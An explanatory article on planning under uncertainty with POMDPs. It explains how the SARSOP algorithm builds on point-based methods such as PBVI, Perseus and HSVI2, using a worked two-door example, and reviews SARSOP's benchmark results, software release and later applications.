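# SARSOP and point-based planning for robots under uncertainty

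## How a robot can plan without knowing its exact state

Before a robot starts to act, the SARSOP algorithm computes a plan for what to do in each state of knowledge the robot may reach. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced it in *SARSOP* (2008) for common robot tasks such as grasping an object or tracking a moving target.

Robots need to plan under uncertainty because they rarely know exactly their own state or that of their surroundings. Wheels slip and sensors misread. Kurniawati's survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) gives the example of an arm that has to lift an oil container without knowing how full it is. If the container is nearly empty, it may fall over when the arm tries to pick it up from the side. The usual mathematical model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

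### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and the observation function Z(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the robot then receives observation o. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that even an endless run of rewards has a finite sum. The planner has all of this as input, but the current state is hidden.

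A robot stands in front of two closed doors, one of them safe. It gets a reward of 10 for going through the safe door and −100 for going through the other. It can also look, which has a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the safe door 85% of the time, or stop, which has a reward of 0. Going through a door or stopping ends the task. This is a variant of the tiger problem in Kaelbling et al. (1998). In the original, the agent can't stop, and each time it opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

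Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief, and Z then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new belief add up to 1. The belief contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, so the robot can discard its history of actions and observations.

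The robot starts with a probability p = 0.5 that the left door is safe. One reading in favour of the left door raises p to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second reading raises it to about 0.97 if it agrees, or returns it to 0.5 if it disagrees. The expected reward for going left is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is −45 at p = 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. A robot that acted only on the most probable state would go through the left door after a single favourable reading and lose 6.5 on average.

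Looking earns nothing itself. Yet a plan to look twice, go if the readings agree and stop otherwise is worth about +3.0 from the start: the readings agree with probability 0.745, going is then worth 6.7, and the two looks cost 2. (These sums leave out the discount, which would trim them a little.) The Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value V∗ at every belief, captures this without any special term for information:

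V∗(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ R(s, a) b(s) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V∗(τ(b, a, o)) }

Here τ(b, a, o) is the updated belief. An action with no immediate reward can still have the highest value if its observations lead to beliefs with high values.

### Plans as vectors

Any fixed plan has an expected reward in each state, and its value at a belief is the average of those rewards, weighted by the belief. The list of expected rewards, one per state, is the plan's α-vector. Going left has the α-vector (10, −100), and going right has (−100, 10).

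| Plan | Left door safe | Right door safe | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.85 | Value at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | −100 | −45 | −6.5 | 6.7 |
| Go right | −100 | 10 | −45 | −83.5 | −96.7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look; go left if the reading favours left, otherwise stop | 7.5 | −16 | −4.3 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Look twice; go if the readings agree, otherwise stop | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

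On a graph with p along the bottom, each plan is a straight line. The two "go" plans are steep lines that cross at −45, and the line for looking twice is flat. At each belief the robot wants the plan with the highest line, so the value function is the upper envelope of all the lines, V(b) = max α · b, where the maximum is over the set Γ of α-vectors. This function is convex and made of straight pieces. It is high at the ends, where the robot nearly knows the state, and lower in the middle. With more states the lines become planes and hyperplanes, but the argument is the same. Each vector is stored with the first action of its plan, so a set of vectors defines a policy. The robot finds the vector with the highest value at its current belief and takes the action stored with it.

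When the robot's belief in one door reaches 0.97, taking a third look is slightly better than going. The best policy is to keep looking until one door has three more readings in its favor than the other, which gives an expected value of about 5.2 from the start. Kaelbling et al. found that a lead of two is enough in the original tiger problem, presumably because each extra reading there also delays the next prize.

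### Why exact solution fails

An exact solver starts from short plans and makes them one step longer at a time. A longer plan consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, one of the old plans to follow. A set of |Γ| old vectors can produce up to |A| · |Γ|^|O| new ones. The two-door problem starts with three vectors (go left, go right, stop). The first step produces 12, the next 147, then 21,612, then about 467 million. Nearly all of them are useless because, at every belief, some other plan does at least as well, but removing them requires solving a linear program for each.

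Pineau, Gordon and Thrun trace the difficulty to two sources in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2006). The "curse of dimensionality" comes from the number of states. Beliefs over n states fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, so a robot on a 10 × 10 grid has a 99-dimensional belief space, and the number of points needed to cover the space at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with n. The "curse of history" comes from the planning horizon, because the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Either can occur without the other. The two-door problem has a one-dimensional belief space and still produced 467 million vectors, while a problem with very many states may have only a few histories that matter. Keeping track of a belief takes much less computation than planning. Robots could do it in real time over a million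 states when exact planning was infeasible beyond a few dozen.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it even less likely to have a fast algorithm than the NP-complete problems. They also showed that unlimited computation beforehand would most likely not help, because the robot could still need more than polynomial time or memory to carry out an optimal policy. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) notes that the general problem is undecidable over an unlimited horizon, so no program can find an optimal policy for every POMDP. With a discount, however, rewards far enough in the future contribute very little, so a finite set of α-vectors can approximate V∗ as closely as desired.

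### Backing up only some beliefs

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, gave up on finding the best plan for every belief. Their algorithm, PBVI, keeps a finite set B of beliefs and at most one α-vector for each. Its basic operation is the backup, which recomputes the value at a belief b from the values of the beliefs that can follow it. For each action and observation the solver works out the next belief and picks the vector αₐ,ₒ in Γ that is highest there. It then combines the picks into one candidate per action,

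αₐ(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) αₐ,ₒ(s′)

and keeps the candidate with the highest value at b.

Suppose B holds the beliefs 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, and Γ holds only go left, go right and stop. At 0.85 the solver tries looking. A reading for the left door would lead to 0.97, where going left is best, and a reading for the right door would lead to 0.5, where stopping is best. The new vector has −1 + 0.85 × 10 = 7.5 for one state and −1 + 0.15 × (−100) = −16 for the other, which raises the value at 0.85 from 0 to 4.0. The backup at 0.15 produces the mirror-image vector. The first round does not improve the value at 0.5, because either reading leads to a belief where stopping is still the best option in Γ. Each round carries improvements back by one step, so in the second round the backup at 0.5 can use the two new vectors, and it produces a flat vector at 3.0.

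The solver never combines every old vector with every other, so a round of backups takes polynomial time. Γ never has more vectors than B has beliefs. Each α-vector has an entry for every state, so it also gives a value at beliefs outside B. If PBVI starts from a low enough vector, with R_min/(1 − γ) in every entry, these values never exceed the true ones.

PBVI builds B gradually, starting with only the initial belief b₀. After some rounds of backups, it simulates one step of each action from every belief in B. For each of these starting beliefs, it adds the resulting belief that is farthest from those already in B. This roughly doubles B, and backups resume. The user can interrupt at any time and take the policy found so far. Pineau and colleagues later compared five ways of choosing beliefs, and the most successful also used each belief's likelihood of occurring and its current value.

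PBVI's error is guaranteed to be at most (R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)², where δ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B. This guarantee is weak in practice. For the two doors with γ = 0.95, the bound is 44,000 δ, so guaranteeing an error below 1 across the whole belief space would take about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs, even though the best policy only ever produces seven. Still, Kurniawati describes PBVI as the breakthrough for robotics, because it found good policies for a problem with 870 states when most benchmarks had fewer than 30.

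### Perseus and HSVI2

PBVI backs up every belief in B in every round, which is often unnecessary because a single new vector can raise the value at many beliefs. For example, the vector found at 0.85 also raises the value at 0.97 from 6.7 to 6.8. Spaan and Vlassis used this observation to build the algorithm in *Perseus* (2004). Perseus first collects a large set of beliefs by letting the robot act at random in simulation. The set held 1,000 to 10,000 beliefs in their experiments with discrete actions. In each round, Perseus backs up a randomly chosen belief, crosses off all beliefs whose value is now at least as high as before the round, and draws the next from those that remain. If a backup doesn't improve the value at the belief it came from, Perseus keeps the old vector there, so no value in the set ever falls. The round ends when no beliefs are left, often after a handful of backups.

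The weakness is in collecting beliefs through random actions. A robot that picks at random among its four actions looks three times in a row only once in 64 tries on average, and the odds shrink quickly for tasks that require gathering information for longer.

Smith and Simmons used heuristic search to choose which beliefs to visit. They introduced their method, HSVI, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004), and a much faster version, HSVI2, in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2005). Both keep a lower and an upper bound on V∗. The lower bound is a set of α-vectors, as in PBVI, and starts from policies that always take the same action. The upper bound needs a different form, because adding a vector to a maximum can never lower the maximum. It is a set of beliefs, each with a value. Because V∗ is convex, interpolating between those values gives an upper bound at every other belief.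 The original HSVI solved a linear program for each interpolation, while HSVI2 uses a faster approximation that never falls below the interpolated value, so it is still an upper bound.

Starting from b₀, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most the gap between the two bounds. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* points out that the upper bound is usually harder to tighten, because it requires reasoning over all possible policies.

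HSVI2 explores one path at a time down from b₀ and backs up each belief on the way back, so an improvement at the end of the path can reach b₀ in one pass. At each belief, it follows the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is poor, further backups lower its upper bound until another action's is higher. Choosing by the lower bound could leave the search stuck on a poor action, because further backups can only raise that action's lower bound. HSVI2 then multiplies each observation's probability by the excess gap at the belief it leads to, and follows the observation with the largest product. The excess gap is the amount by which the gap between the bounds exceeds the tolerance. At depth t the tolerance is ε/γᵗ, where ε is the target gap at b₀. It grows with depth because discounting shrinks the effect of deeper errors on b₀. The path ends where the gap is within tolerance.

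In the two-door problem, a robot that could see the state would collect 10, so the upper bound starts at 10 everywhere. The lower bound at a belief of 0.5 is 0, the value of stopping. Take γ = 0.95 and ε = 1. Along the search path, the robot looks once, reaches a belief of 0.85, and looks again. A second reading that agrees with the first has probability 0.745 and leads to 0.97, where the gap between the bounds is only 3.3. A reading that disagrees has probability 0.255 and leads back to 0.5, where the gap is 10. Even before the tolerance is subtracted, multiplying each gap by its probability gives 2.47 for agreement and 2.55 for disagreement, so the search follows the less likely reading. It would keep alternating between 0.5 and 0.85 until the tolerated gap passed 10, at step 45. In their 2004 experiments, Smith and Simmons avoided this by setting the target for each path just below the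 current gap at b₀, so that early paths are short and later ones run deeper.

Kurniawati and colleagues kept HSVI2's method for choosing actions and observations. They changed the rule for ending a path because, as a path gets deeper, a larger share of the beliefs it can reach are ones that no optimal policy would lead to.

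## How SARSOP works

A planner can leave out the beliefs that no optimal policy leads to only if it knows which ones they are. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) analyzed how much that knowledge helps and how hard it is to get. They started from the benchmark Tag, in which a robot chases a target that moves away from it across a grid of 29 cells. The problem has 870 states, yet HSVI2 found a good policy in less than a minute. Hsu and colleagues sampled beliefs that the robot can reach and found that they span at least 860 of the 870 dimensions, so the speed can't be explained by reachable beliefs filling only a few dimensions.

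### Covering the reachable beliefs

So they measured size by the beliefs the robot can reach from its initial belief b₀. R(b₀) is the set of beliefs it can reach under any actions, and R∗(b₀) is the set it can reach when it acts optimally. In the two-door problem, R(b₀) is infinite because the robot can keep looking forever. R∗(b₀) has only seven beliefs, from a lead of three readings for one door to a lead of three for the other.

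A δ-cover of a set of beliefs is a collection of points such that every belief in the set is within distance δ of one of them. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The covering number C(δ) is the size of the smallest δ-cover. It matters for planning because nearby beliefs have similar values. If two beliefs are δ apart, their optimal values differ by at most R_max δ/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step.

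Hsu and colleagues proved that a solver can find V∗(b₀) to within an error ε in time polynomial in the covering number of R(b₀):

O( C((1 − γ)²ε / 4γR_max)² · log_γ((1 − γ)ε / 2R_max) )

The result treats the numbers of states, actions and observations as constants. Its proof gives an algorithm that searches the tree of beliefs below b₀ and stores the beliefs it has already valued at each depth. When the algorithm reaches a new belief close to a stored one at the same depth, it copies the stored value and doesn't search below the new belief. Discounting limits the depth of the search, and the covering number limits how many beliefs it has to expand at each depth.

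For the two doors, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the formula gives a radius of about 0.0000066. Even at that radius, the 17 beliefs with a lead of up to eight readings either way cover every reachable belief, because longer leads are so close to certainty that the beliefs with a lead of eight cover them. PBVI's guarantee needed about 44,000 beliefs. Tag is also easier than it looks, because the robot always sees its own position. Its belief spreads only over the target's possible positions, so the reachable beliefs form a union of pieces with about 29 dimensions each. The covering number is also smaller when beliefs give weight to only a few states or vary smoothly over the states.

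In many robot tasks, though, R(b₀) is large and only R∗(b₀) is small. Hsu and colleagues proved that approximating V∗(b₀) is still NP-hard when R∗(b₀) has a small covering number, and even when a small set of α-vectors can represent an optimal policy. Their proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a graph can visit every vertex exactly once. A searcher has to pass a target hidden at a random vertex, and moves along the graph's edges are penalized half as much as other moves. If a Hamiltonian cycle exists, following it is optimal, and the searcher passes through only about as many beliefs as there are vertices. If none exists, the optimal value is at least 1 lower, so computing the value with an error below 0.5 would reveal whether the cycle exists.

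Now suppose that the solver receives a δ-cover C of R∗(b₀) as part of its input, with every point of the cover inside R∗(b₀) and δ = (1 − γ)²ε / (2γR_max). The time becomes polynomial again:

O( |C|² + |C| · log_γ((1 − γ)ε / 2R_max) )

The solver only has to back up the points in the cover. If an action can lead to a belief farther than δ from every one of them, the optimal policy does not take that action, so the solver can rule it out.

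Finding the cover must therefore be the hard part. An algorithm that always found a small one quickly would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which few computer scientists think possible. SARSOP looks for an approximate cover by sampling beliefs that seem, on its current bounds, to be in or near R∗(b₀). This heuristic doesn't guarantee that the samples will cover R∗(b₀) in any reasonable time. If there are several optimal policies, SARSOP aims to cover all the beliefs that any of them can reach.

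Zhang, Hsu and Lee (2014), in *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-Based POMDP Planning*, later gave the heuristic some support. A solver that always follows the action with the highest upper bound never explores an action whose initial upper bound is below V∗. They proved that approximation takes time polynomial in the covering number of the remaining space. That space shrinks to R∗(b₀) as the initial upper bound approaches the true values. But the algorithm in their proof also stops a search path when it reaches a belief close to a stored one, and SARSOP does not. The time bound they cite for HSVI2 is essentially the time needed to search the whole tree to a fixed depth.

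### From HSVI2 to SARSOP

The name SARSOP, which stands for "Successive Approximations of the Reachable Space under Optimal Policies", is older than the 2008 algorithm. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2006) used it in *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space*, with "the Optimal Policy" in the singular. (The technical report's cover is dated April 2006, but they later cited it as April 2007.) Their SARSOP was HSVI2 with two pruning rules added. It sampled as HSVI2 does, then deleted the branches that its bounds showed to be suboptimal. They compared this to rejection sampling and wrote that, ideally, the sampler would not generate the beliefs in those branches. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2008), in *A Point-Based POMDP Planner for Target Tracking*, used much the same version to plan for a robot that stays near an elderly person at home.

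Kurniawati and colleagues changed how beliefs are sampled in the paper that introduced the current algorithm. The earlier version compared bounds only between the actions available at a single belief. The new one sets target values at the root, b₀, and at each step down the tree, calculates the value the next belief would need for the root to reach those targets.

### Sampling

SARSOP repeatedly samples new beliefs, performs backups and prunes. It stops when the gap between the bounds at b₀ is small enough or the time is up. The sampled beliefs form a tree with b₀ at the root, where each branch stands for an action and the observation that follows. Both bounds have the same form as in HSVI2. The initial upper bound usually comes from a simplified problem in which the robot learns the true state one step late. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* calls this the fast informed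 bound.

Each sampling path starts at b₀ and, as in HSVI2, follows the action with the highest upper bound. It then follows the observation with the largest product of probability and the gap between the upper and lower bounds, whereas HSVI2 subtracts the tolerance from the gap before multiplying.

In the two-door problem, the upper bound starts at 10 everywhere, so looking can be worth at most −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5. Once one door has a lead of three readings, going is worth 9.4, so the sampled path stops looking. This choice of action therefore keeps all the beliefs sampled before the task ends among the seven in R∗(b₀). On larger problems, the upper bounds seldom rule out actions this early, and which beliefs are sampled depends heavily on where each path ends.

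HSVI2 ends a path when the gap at depth t is at most εγ⁻ᵗ, which is about 4.7 at depth 30 with ε = 1 and γ = 0.95. If every path ends this way, the gap at the root is at most ε. Kurniawati and colleagues considered this condition reasonable but inadequate, because a smaller ε makes the paths deeper and wastes more samples outside R∗(b₀). But some large rewards are found only deep in the tree, and a solver that kept every path short would miss them.

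Their answer was to pass two targets down the path, L for the lower bound and U for the upper bound. At the root, L is the current lower bound and U is L + ε. The lower target is there to decide when going deeper is likely to pay off. A better value at a belief only improves its parent if the action leading there beats the parent's other actions. So SARSOP first sets L′ to the larger of L and the best lower bound of any action at b. It then solves this equation for Lₒ, the target for the next belief:

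L′ = Σₛ R(s, a) b(s) + γ [ P(o | b, a) Lₒ + Σ P(o′ | b, a) lower(τ(b, a, o′)) ]

The last sum is over the other observations, o′ ≠ o, and lower(·) is the current lower bound. At the start of the two-door problem, the root's lower bound is 0, from stopping. Looking has a reward of −1 and leads to a belief of 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, and the lower bound at both is 0. The equation is 0 = −1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × Lₒ, so Lₒ is about 2.1. Backing up the belief 0.85 can improve the root only if that belief is worth more than 2.1. A single backup there gives 3.7, which raises the root's lower bound from 0 to about 0.8.

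SARSOP has to predict a belief's value before doing that work. It sorts beliefs into bins by their initial upper bound and their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is, and predicts that a new belief's value is the average of the values already computed in its bin. If the bin is empty, the prediction is the belief's initial upper bound, which is optimistic and so favours exploring. For the two doors, 0.85 and 0.15 share a bin, and the value computed for one is correct for the other, but in general two equally uncertain beliefs can have very different values. If the prediction is above the lower target, the path continues past the usual threshold, which the paper calls selective deep sampling. To guard against bad predictions, SARSOP still ends the path once the gap is below κεγ⁻ᵗ, with κ = 0.5 in the 2008 implementation. In the example above, this limit is about 2.3 at depth 30.

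Lower bounds get this preference because improvements to them propagate up the tree more easily. One good action is enough to raise the lower bound at a belief. To reduce the upper bound, the solver has to reduce it for every action whose upper bound is still too high.

The upper target can end a path early. SARSOP computes it with the same kind of equation, using upper bounds for the other observations. Suppose the lower bound at the two-door root has reached 3.5 and ε is 1, so the upper target U is 4.5. Then the upper bounds at 0.85 and 0.15 must average about 5.8. If the one at 0.15 is already down to 5.1, the one at 0.85 only has to fall to 6.5, because a tight bound elsewhere in the tree can make up for a loose one here. Under HSVI2's threshold, both would have to fall to about 5.8.

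Putting the two together, a path ends at b if the predicted value is no higher than L and

upper(b) ≤ max{ U, lower(b) + εγ⁻ᵗ }

In their experiments with SARSOP, Zhang and colleagues set the target ε to half the current gap between the bounds at the root before each path, so the target shrank as the bounds improved.

### Backups and pruning

After sampling, SARSOP performs the same α-vector backup as PBVI at selected beliefs in the tree. The 2006 version backed up every belief on the latest path, from the bottom up. A backup compares every vector in Γ at every belief that could follow, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of Γ. Hsu and colleagues found that backups usually took more than 90% of the running time, so keeping Γ small is a priority in SARSOP's design.

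Pruning starts with beliefs. If the upper bound of an action at a belief b is lower than the lower bound of another action there, no optimal policy takes the first action at b, and SARSOP deletes the branch below it. At the start of the two-door problem, going at once is worth −45 and stopping is worth 0. Looking twice and going only if the readings agree guarantees about 2.5 after discounting, so both of those actions are ruled out. Deleting them saves little because both end the task, but in a navigation problem such a branch could contain everything that might happen after a wrong turn. SARSOP may have sampled much of that branch earlier, while the action's upper bound was still too high.

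A deleted belief may still be in R∗(b₀), since the robot may reach the same belief by another route. Kurniawati and colleagues accept this because the benefit of a smaller tree usually outweighs the loss, and later paths can reach the belief again.

Pruning α-vectors requires more care. Other solvers usually delete a vector only if, at every belief in the whole belief space, some other vector gives at least as high a value. Ideally, SARSOP would check this only over R∗(b₀), but it does not know that set, so it checks the beliefs currently in its tree instead. This allows it to delete far more vectors, but the sampled beliefs only approximate R∗(b₀), and the robot may reach a belief slightly different from them when it follows the policy.

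Two of the undiscounted plans for the two doors are nearly tied in this way. At 0.97, "look; go left if the reading favours left, otherwise stop" is worth 6.8 and "go left" is worth 6.7. A solver that compared them only at 0.97 would discard "go left", even though it is the better plan above 0.971, where the two lines cross. SARSOP therefore requires δ-dominance, which means that one vector dominates another at b only if it is at least as good at every belief within a distance δ of b. (This δ is a setting of the program and is unrelated to the radius in the theorems.) To check this, the solver only has to compute how far b is from the place where the two vectors cross. At 0.97, both plans are kept if δ = 0.01, but if δ = 0.0001, "go left" is kept only if it is still needed at some other belief.

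In Hsu and colleagues' target-tracking version, the solver records the beliefs at which each vector is undominated and deletes a vector when none remain. The comparison also includes the corners of the belief space, where the robot is certain of the state. Including them keeps some vectors from being deleted early on, when the tree has few beliefs. In this example, the solver would keep "go left" because it is the best plan when the left door is certainly safe.

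The savings can be large. On Tiger Grid, a small navigation problem, the 2006 version kept 148 α-vectors, compared with 1,441 for HSVI2 under matching settings, and the policies earned about the same reward. Belief pruning helped less, and Hsu and colleagues suspected that their upper bound was too weak to rule out many actions. The best δ varies by problem. On Tag, 0.0001 was about four times as fast as either 0.01 or 0. Rock Sample, in which a rover must decide which rocks to sample, was sensitive to the setting. Around some beliefs, the best action changes within a very short distance, so even a small δ easily deletes vectors that matter. In 2008, Kurniawati and colleagues used 0.01 for problems with around 10,000 states or more and 0.0001 for much smaller ones.

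### What the gap means

When SARSOP stops, V∗(b₀) lies between the two bounds. If the policy earns at least the lower bound, it falls short of the best possible policy by at most the gap between them. Smith and Simmons proved that HSVI's policy does earn at least the lower bound, but HSVI deletes an α-vector only when a single other vector is at least as good in every state. SARSOP prunes more aggressively and could delete a vector that an earlier backup relied on, so its policy could earn a little less than the lower bound. This does not seem to be a problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated SARSOP's policies on four large robot tasks, and the average reward was above the lower bound in all four.

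A wide gap is harder to interpret, because either bound may be loose. On a three-dimensional navigation task, SARSOP's bounds after almost 10,000 seconds were −100 and 754,877. Its policy was bad, because a solver by Zhang and colleagues that spreads its samples more widely found one that earned about 200,000. On cheng.D3-3, a problem with three states, the upper bound was loose instead. The supplement to *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-based POMDP Planning* (2014) lists SARSOP's bounds as 7,457 and 7,585. GapMin, a solver that puts more work into the upper bound, lowered it to 7,462. SARSOP's policy was therefore within about 5 of the optimum, although its own bounds were more than 100 apart.

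Upper bounds are often loose. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on nine larger benchmarks was still 9% to 156% of the lower bound after an hour. Starting from a tighter upper bound, which assumes that the robot learns the state two steps late instead of one, narrowed the gap on eight of the nine.

Even a small gap between SARSOP's bounds applies only to the starting belief, b₀. A robot that starts from a different belief can use the same policy, but the gap there may be much larger. The bounds are also for the average over many runs, and even the optimal policy for the two-door problem goes through the wrong door about once in 180 runs. Finally, the bounds assume that the model is accurate. If the sensor is right 75% of the time instead of the 85% the planner assumed, that same policy is worth about −0.1 instead of the 3.8 that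 SARSOP's bounds would converge to.

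## Benchmark results, later use and limits

In 2008, Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, which they considered the best solver available, on six simulated robot tasks.

### The 2008 experiments

In Underwater Navigation, a vehicle has to cross a map of 51 × 52 cells from the left edge to the right. Rocks near the destinations could damage it. It starts in one of several cells on the left edge, all equally likely. At each step it can stay where it is or move up, down, right or diagonally to the right. Visibility is so poor that it can find its position only from beacons along the top and bottom edges. The model has 103 observations, presumably one for each of the 102 cells on those two edges and one for everywhere else.

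The shortest route is straight across, but a vehicle that takes it reaches the rocks without knowing which row it is in. Under the best policy, the vehicle moves diagonally until it reaches the top or bottom edge, finds its exact position there, and then passes the rocks safely. A planner designed as if the vehicle always knows its position would not choose this detour. SARSOP's initial upper bound has nearly the same flaw, since it is usually computed as if the vehicle learns its position one step late. Backups have to lower the bound along the straight paths before the search turns to the diagonal ones.

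In Grasping, a robot arm has to get its two fingers on either side of a stepped block and can find their position only by touch. In Integrated Exploration, a flood has left at most two bridges usable. The robot doesn't know which, and can either try a bridge as a shortcut or take a longer route. In Homecare, a robot follows an elderly person around the house. It earns a reward if it arrives while the person's call button is still on, but moving uses power. The remaining tasks are Tag and a version of Rock Sample with eight rocks on a 7 × 7 grid.

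Kurniawati and colleagues used long runs to estimate how much reward a near-optimal policy earns on each task. They then gave each solver up to two hours to reach that reward. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals from simulating the finished policies.

| Task | States | SARSOP reward | SARSOP time | HSVI2 reward | HSVI2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater Navigation | 2,653 | 722.59 ± 1.30 | 72 s | 721.45 ± 0.75 | 720 s |
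| Grasping | 1,253 | 320.00 ± 0.16 | 8 s | 319.88 ± 0.14 | 60 s |
| Homecare | 5,408 | 16.86 ± 0.45 | 960 s | 16.88 ± 0.37 | 2,880 s |
| Integrated Exploration | 15,517 | 1.58 ± 0.03 million | 5,400 s | 1.41 ± 0.02 million | 5,400 s |
| | | | | 1.43 ± 0.02 million | 7,200 s |
| Tag | 870 | −6.13 ± 0.12 | 6 s | −7.43 ± 0.11 | 6 s |
| | | | | −6.40 ± 0.10 | 7,200 s |
| Rock Sample | 12,545 | 21.27 ± 0.13 | 400 s | 21.27 ± 0.09 | 250 s |

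On Underwater Navigation, Grasping and Homecare, SARSOP took between a tenth and a third as long as HSVI2 to reach the same reward. On Integrated Exploration and Tag, HSVI2 did not reach SARSOP's reward within its time limit.

HSVI2 ran on Tag for two hours because that was the experiment's time limit, so the result doesn't establish a 1,200-fold speed-up for SARSOP. Kurniawati later wrote in her survey that HSVI2 took two hours to generate its Tag policy, but it might have reached −6.40 long before the limit, or might have needed much longer to reach SARSOP's −6.13. The final rewards also differ by only about 4%.

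HSVI2 outperformed SARSOP on Rock Sample because of masking, which computes only the α-vector entries it needs. The rover always knows its own position, so most entries are irrelevant at any given belief. Without masking, HSVI2 reached a reward of only 18.98 after 400 seconds. Kurniawati and colleagues left masking out of SARSOP because it helps much less when movements are uncertain and observations are noisy, as they usually are on real robots.

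SARSOP's developers ran these tests themselves, on one PC and against one other algorithm, HSVI2. They used an optimized program by HSVI2's original author, so they were not comparing SARSOP with a weak copy. But the two programs differ in sampling, pruning and implementation, and the developers did not switch off individual parts of SARSOP to measure what each contributed. For Integrated Exploration, they set the pruning distance δ to 0.0001, against their own rule of thumb for large problems. The tests used no physical robot, and the simulator used the same model as the planner, so the results don't show how well the policies work when the model is wrong.

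### Software and recognition

Kurniawati and colleagues released SARSOP in July 2008 as part of a C++ package called APPL. It reads a POMDP file and writes a policy file. Some of its code comes from an early version of HSVI2. In September 2009 the main solver switched to a mixed-observability representation, which Ong, Png, Hsu and Lee had introduced that year for tasks in which the robot knows part of the state exactly.

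In Rock Sample, the rover's position is known but the quality of the rocks is hidden. With ten rocks on a 10 × 10 grid, there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 combinations of rover position and rock quality, and an ordinary α-vector needs an entry for each. A solver that uses mixed observability keeps a separate set of vectors for each rover position, so each vector needs only 1,024 entries, one per combination of good and bad rocks. Masking saved the same kind of work in HSVI2. Kurniawati reports that SARSOP has found good policies for this problem, which has more than six times as many states as the largest task of 2008. The representation does not help in Underwater Navigation, where the hidden part of the state is the vehicle's own position.

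The 2008 paper by Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS). It later won RSS's *Test of Time Award* (2021), which goes to the highest-impact papers that are at least ten years old. Hsu told NUS Computing (2021), the computing school at the National University of Singapore, that the work had opened the way for principled planning in autonomous driving, aircraft collision avoidance and robot grasping. Not all such systems run SARSOP, and Hsu's own group uses a later solver, DESPOT, to drive its robot vehicle.

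### Uses outside robotics

A reward function can make it hard to tell how reliable a policy is. An expected reward of 21.27 on Rock Sample doesn't measure how often the rover picks up a bad rock. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used SARSOP to find the policy most likely to satisfy a rule written in temporal logic. One of their rules for the rover was to collect a good rock, reach the exit and never pick up a bad rock.

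Their method turns the rule into an automaton that tracks which parts the robot has fulfilled or broken, and adds the automaton's state to the state of the POMDP. The robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching a state from which success is certain, and 0 otherwise. With no discount (γ = 1), the value of a policy equals its probability of success, so SARSOP's bounds become bounds on that probability. On the 12,545-state Rock Sample, the whole computation took 87 seconds and put the best possible chance of success at about 98%, with a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points between the bounds. Without a discount, however, the gap that SARSOP allows no longer grows with depth, and the covering-number guarantees no longer apply.

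Engineers have used SARSOP to decide when to inspect and repair structures. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi, 2019) compared it with Perseus and FRTDP, another heuristic search solver. On one problem, a corroding concrete port deck with 14,009 states, SARSOP found a good policy early, while FRTDP took about 24 hours to converge when inspections were optional. After at most a day, the estimated lifetime costs were 198.3 for FRTDP, 198.5 for SARSOP and 199.0 for Perseus, with margins of error between 1.0 and 2.8. SARSOP's advantage in this independent test was therefore speed, since the solvers' results after a day did not differ measurably. Andriotis and colleagues attribute FRTDP's final convergence to masking, the technique that had beaten SARSOP on Rock Sample.

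One study estimated how much an owner should pay for permanent sensors by solving the maintenance problem once with optional inspections and once with continuous free monitoring, then taking the difference in cost. The difference was between 14 and 17, depending on the solver, or about 7% of the lifetime cost. The margin of error on each estimate was almost 5, so a policy accurate enough for maintenance may still give only a rough price for the sensors.

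### SARSOP as a baseline

SARSOP can also serve as a reference for methods that scale further but provide no bounds. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) studied systems of four deteriorating components. In the decentralized methods they tested, each component has its own learning agent, which decides whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing, whereas SARSOP plans for all four components together.

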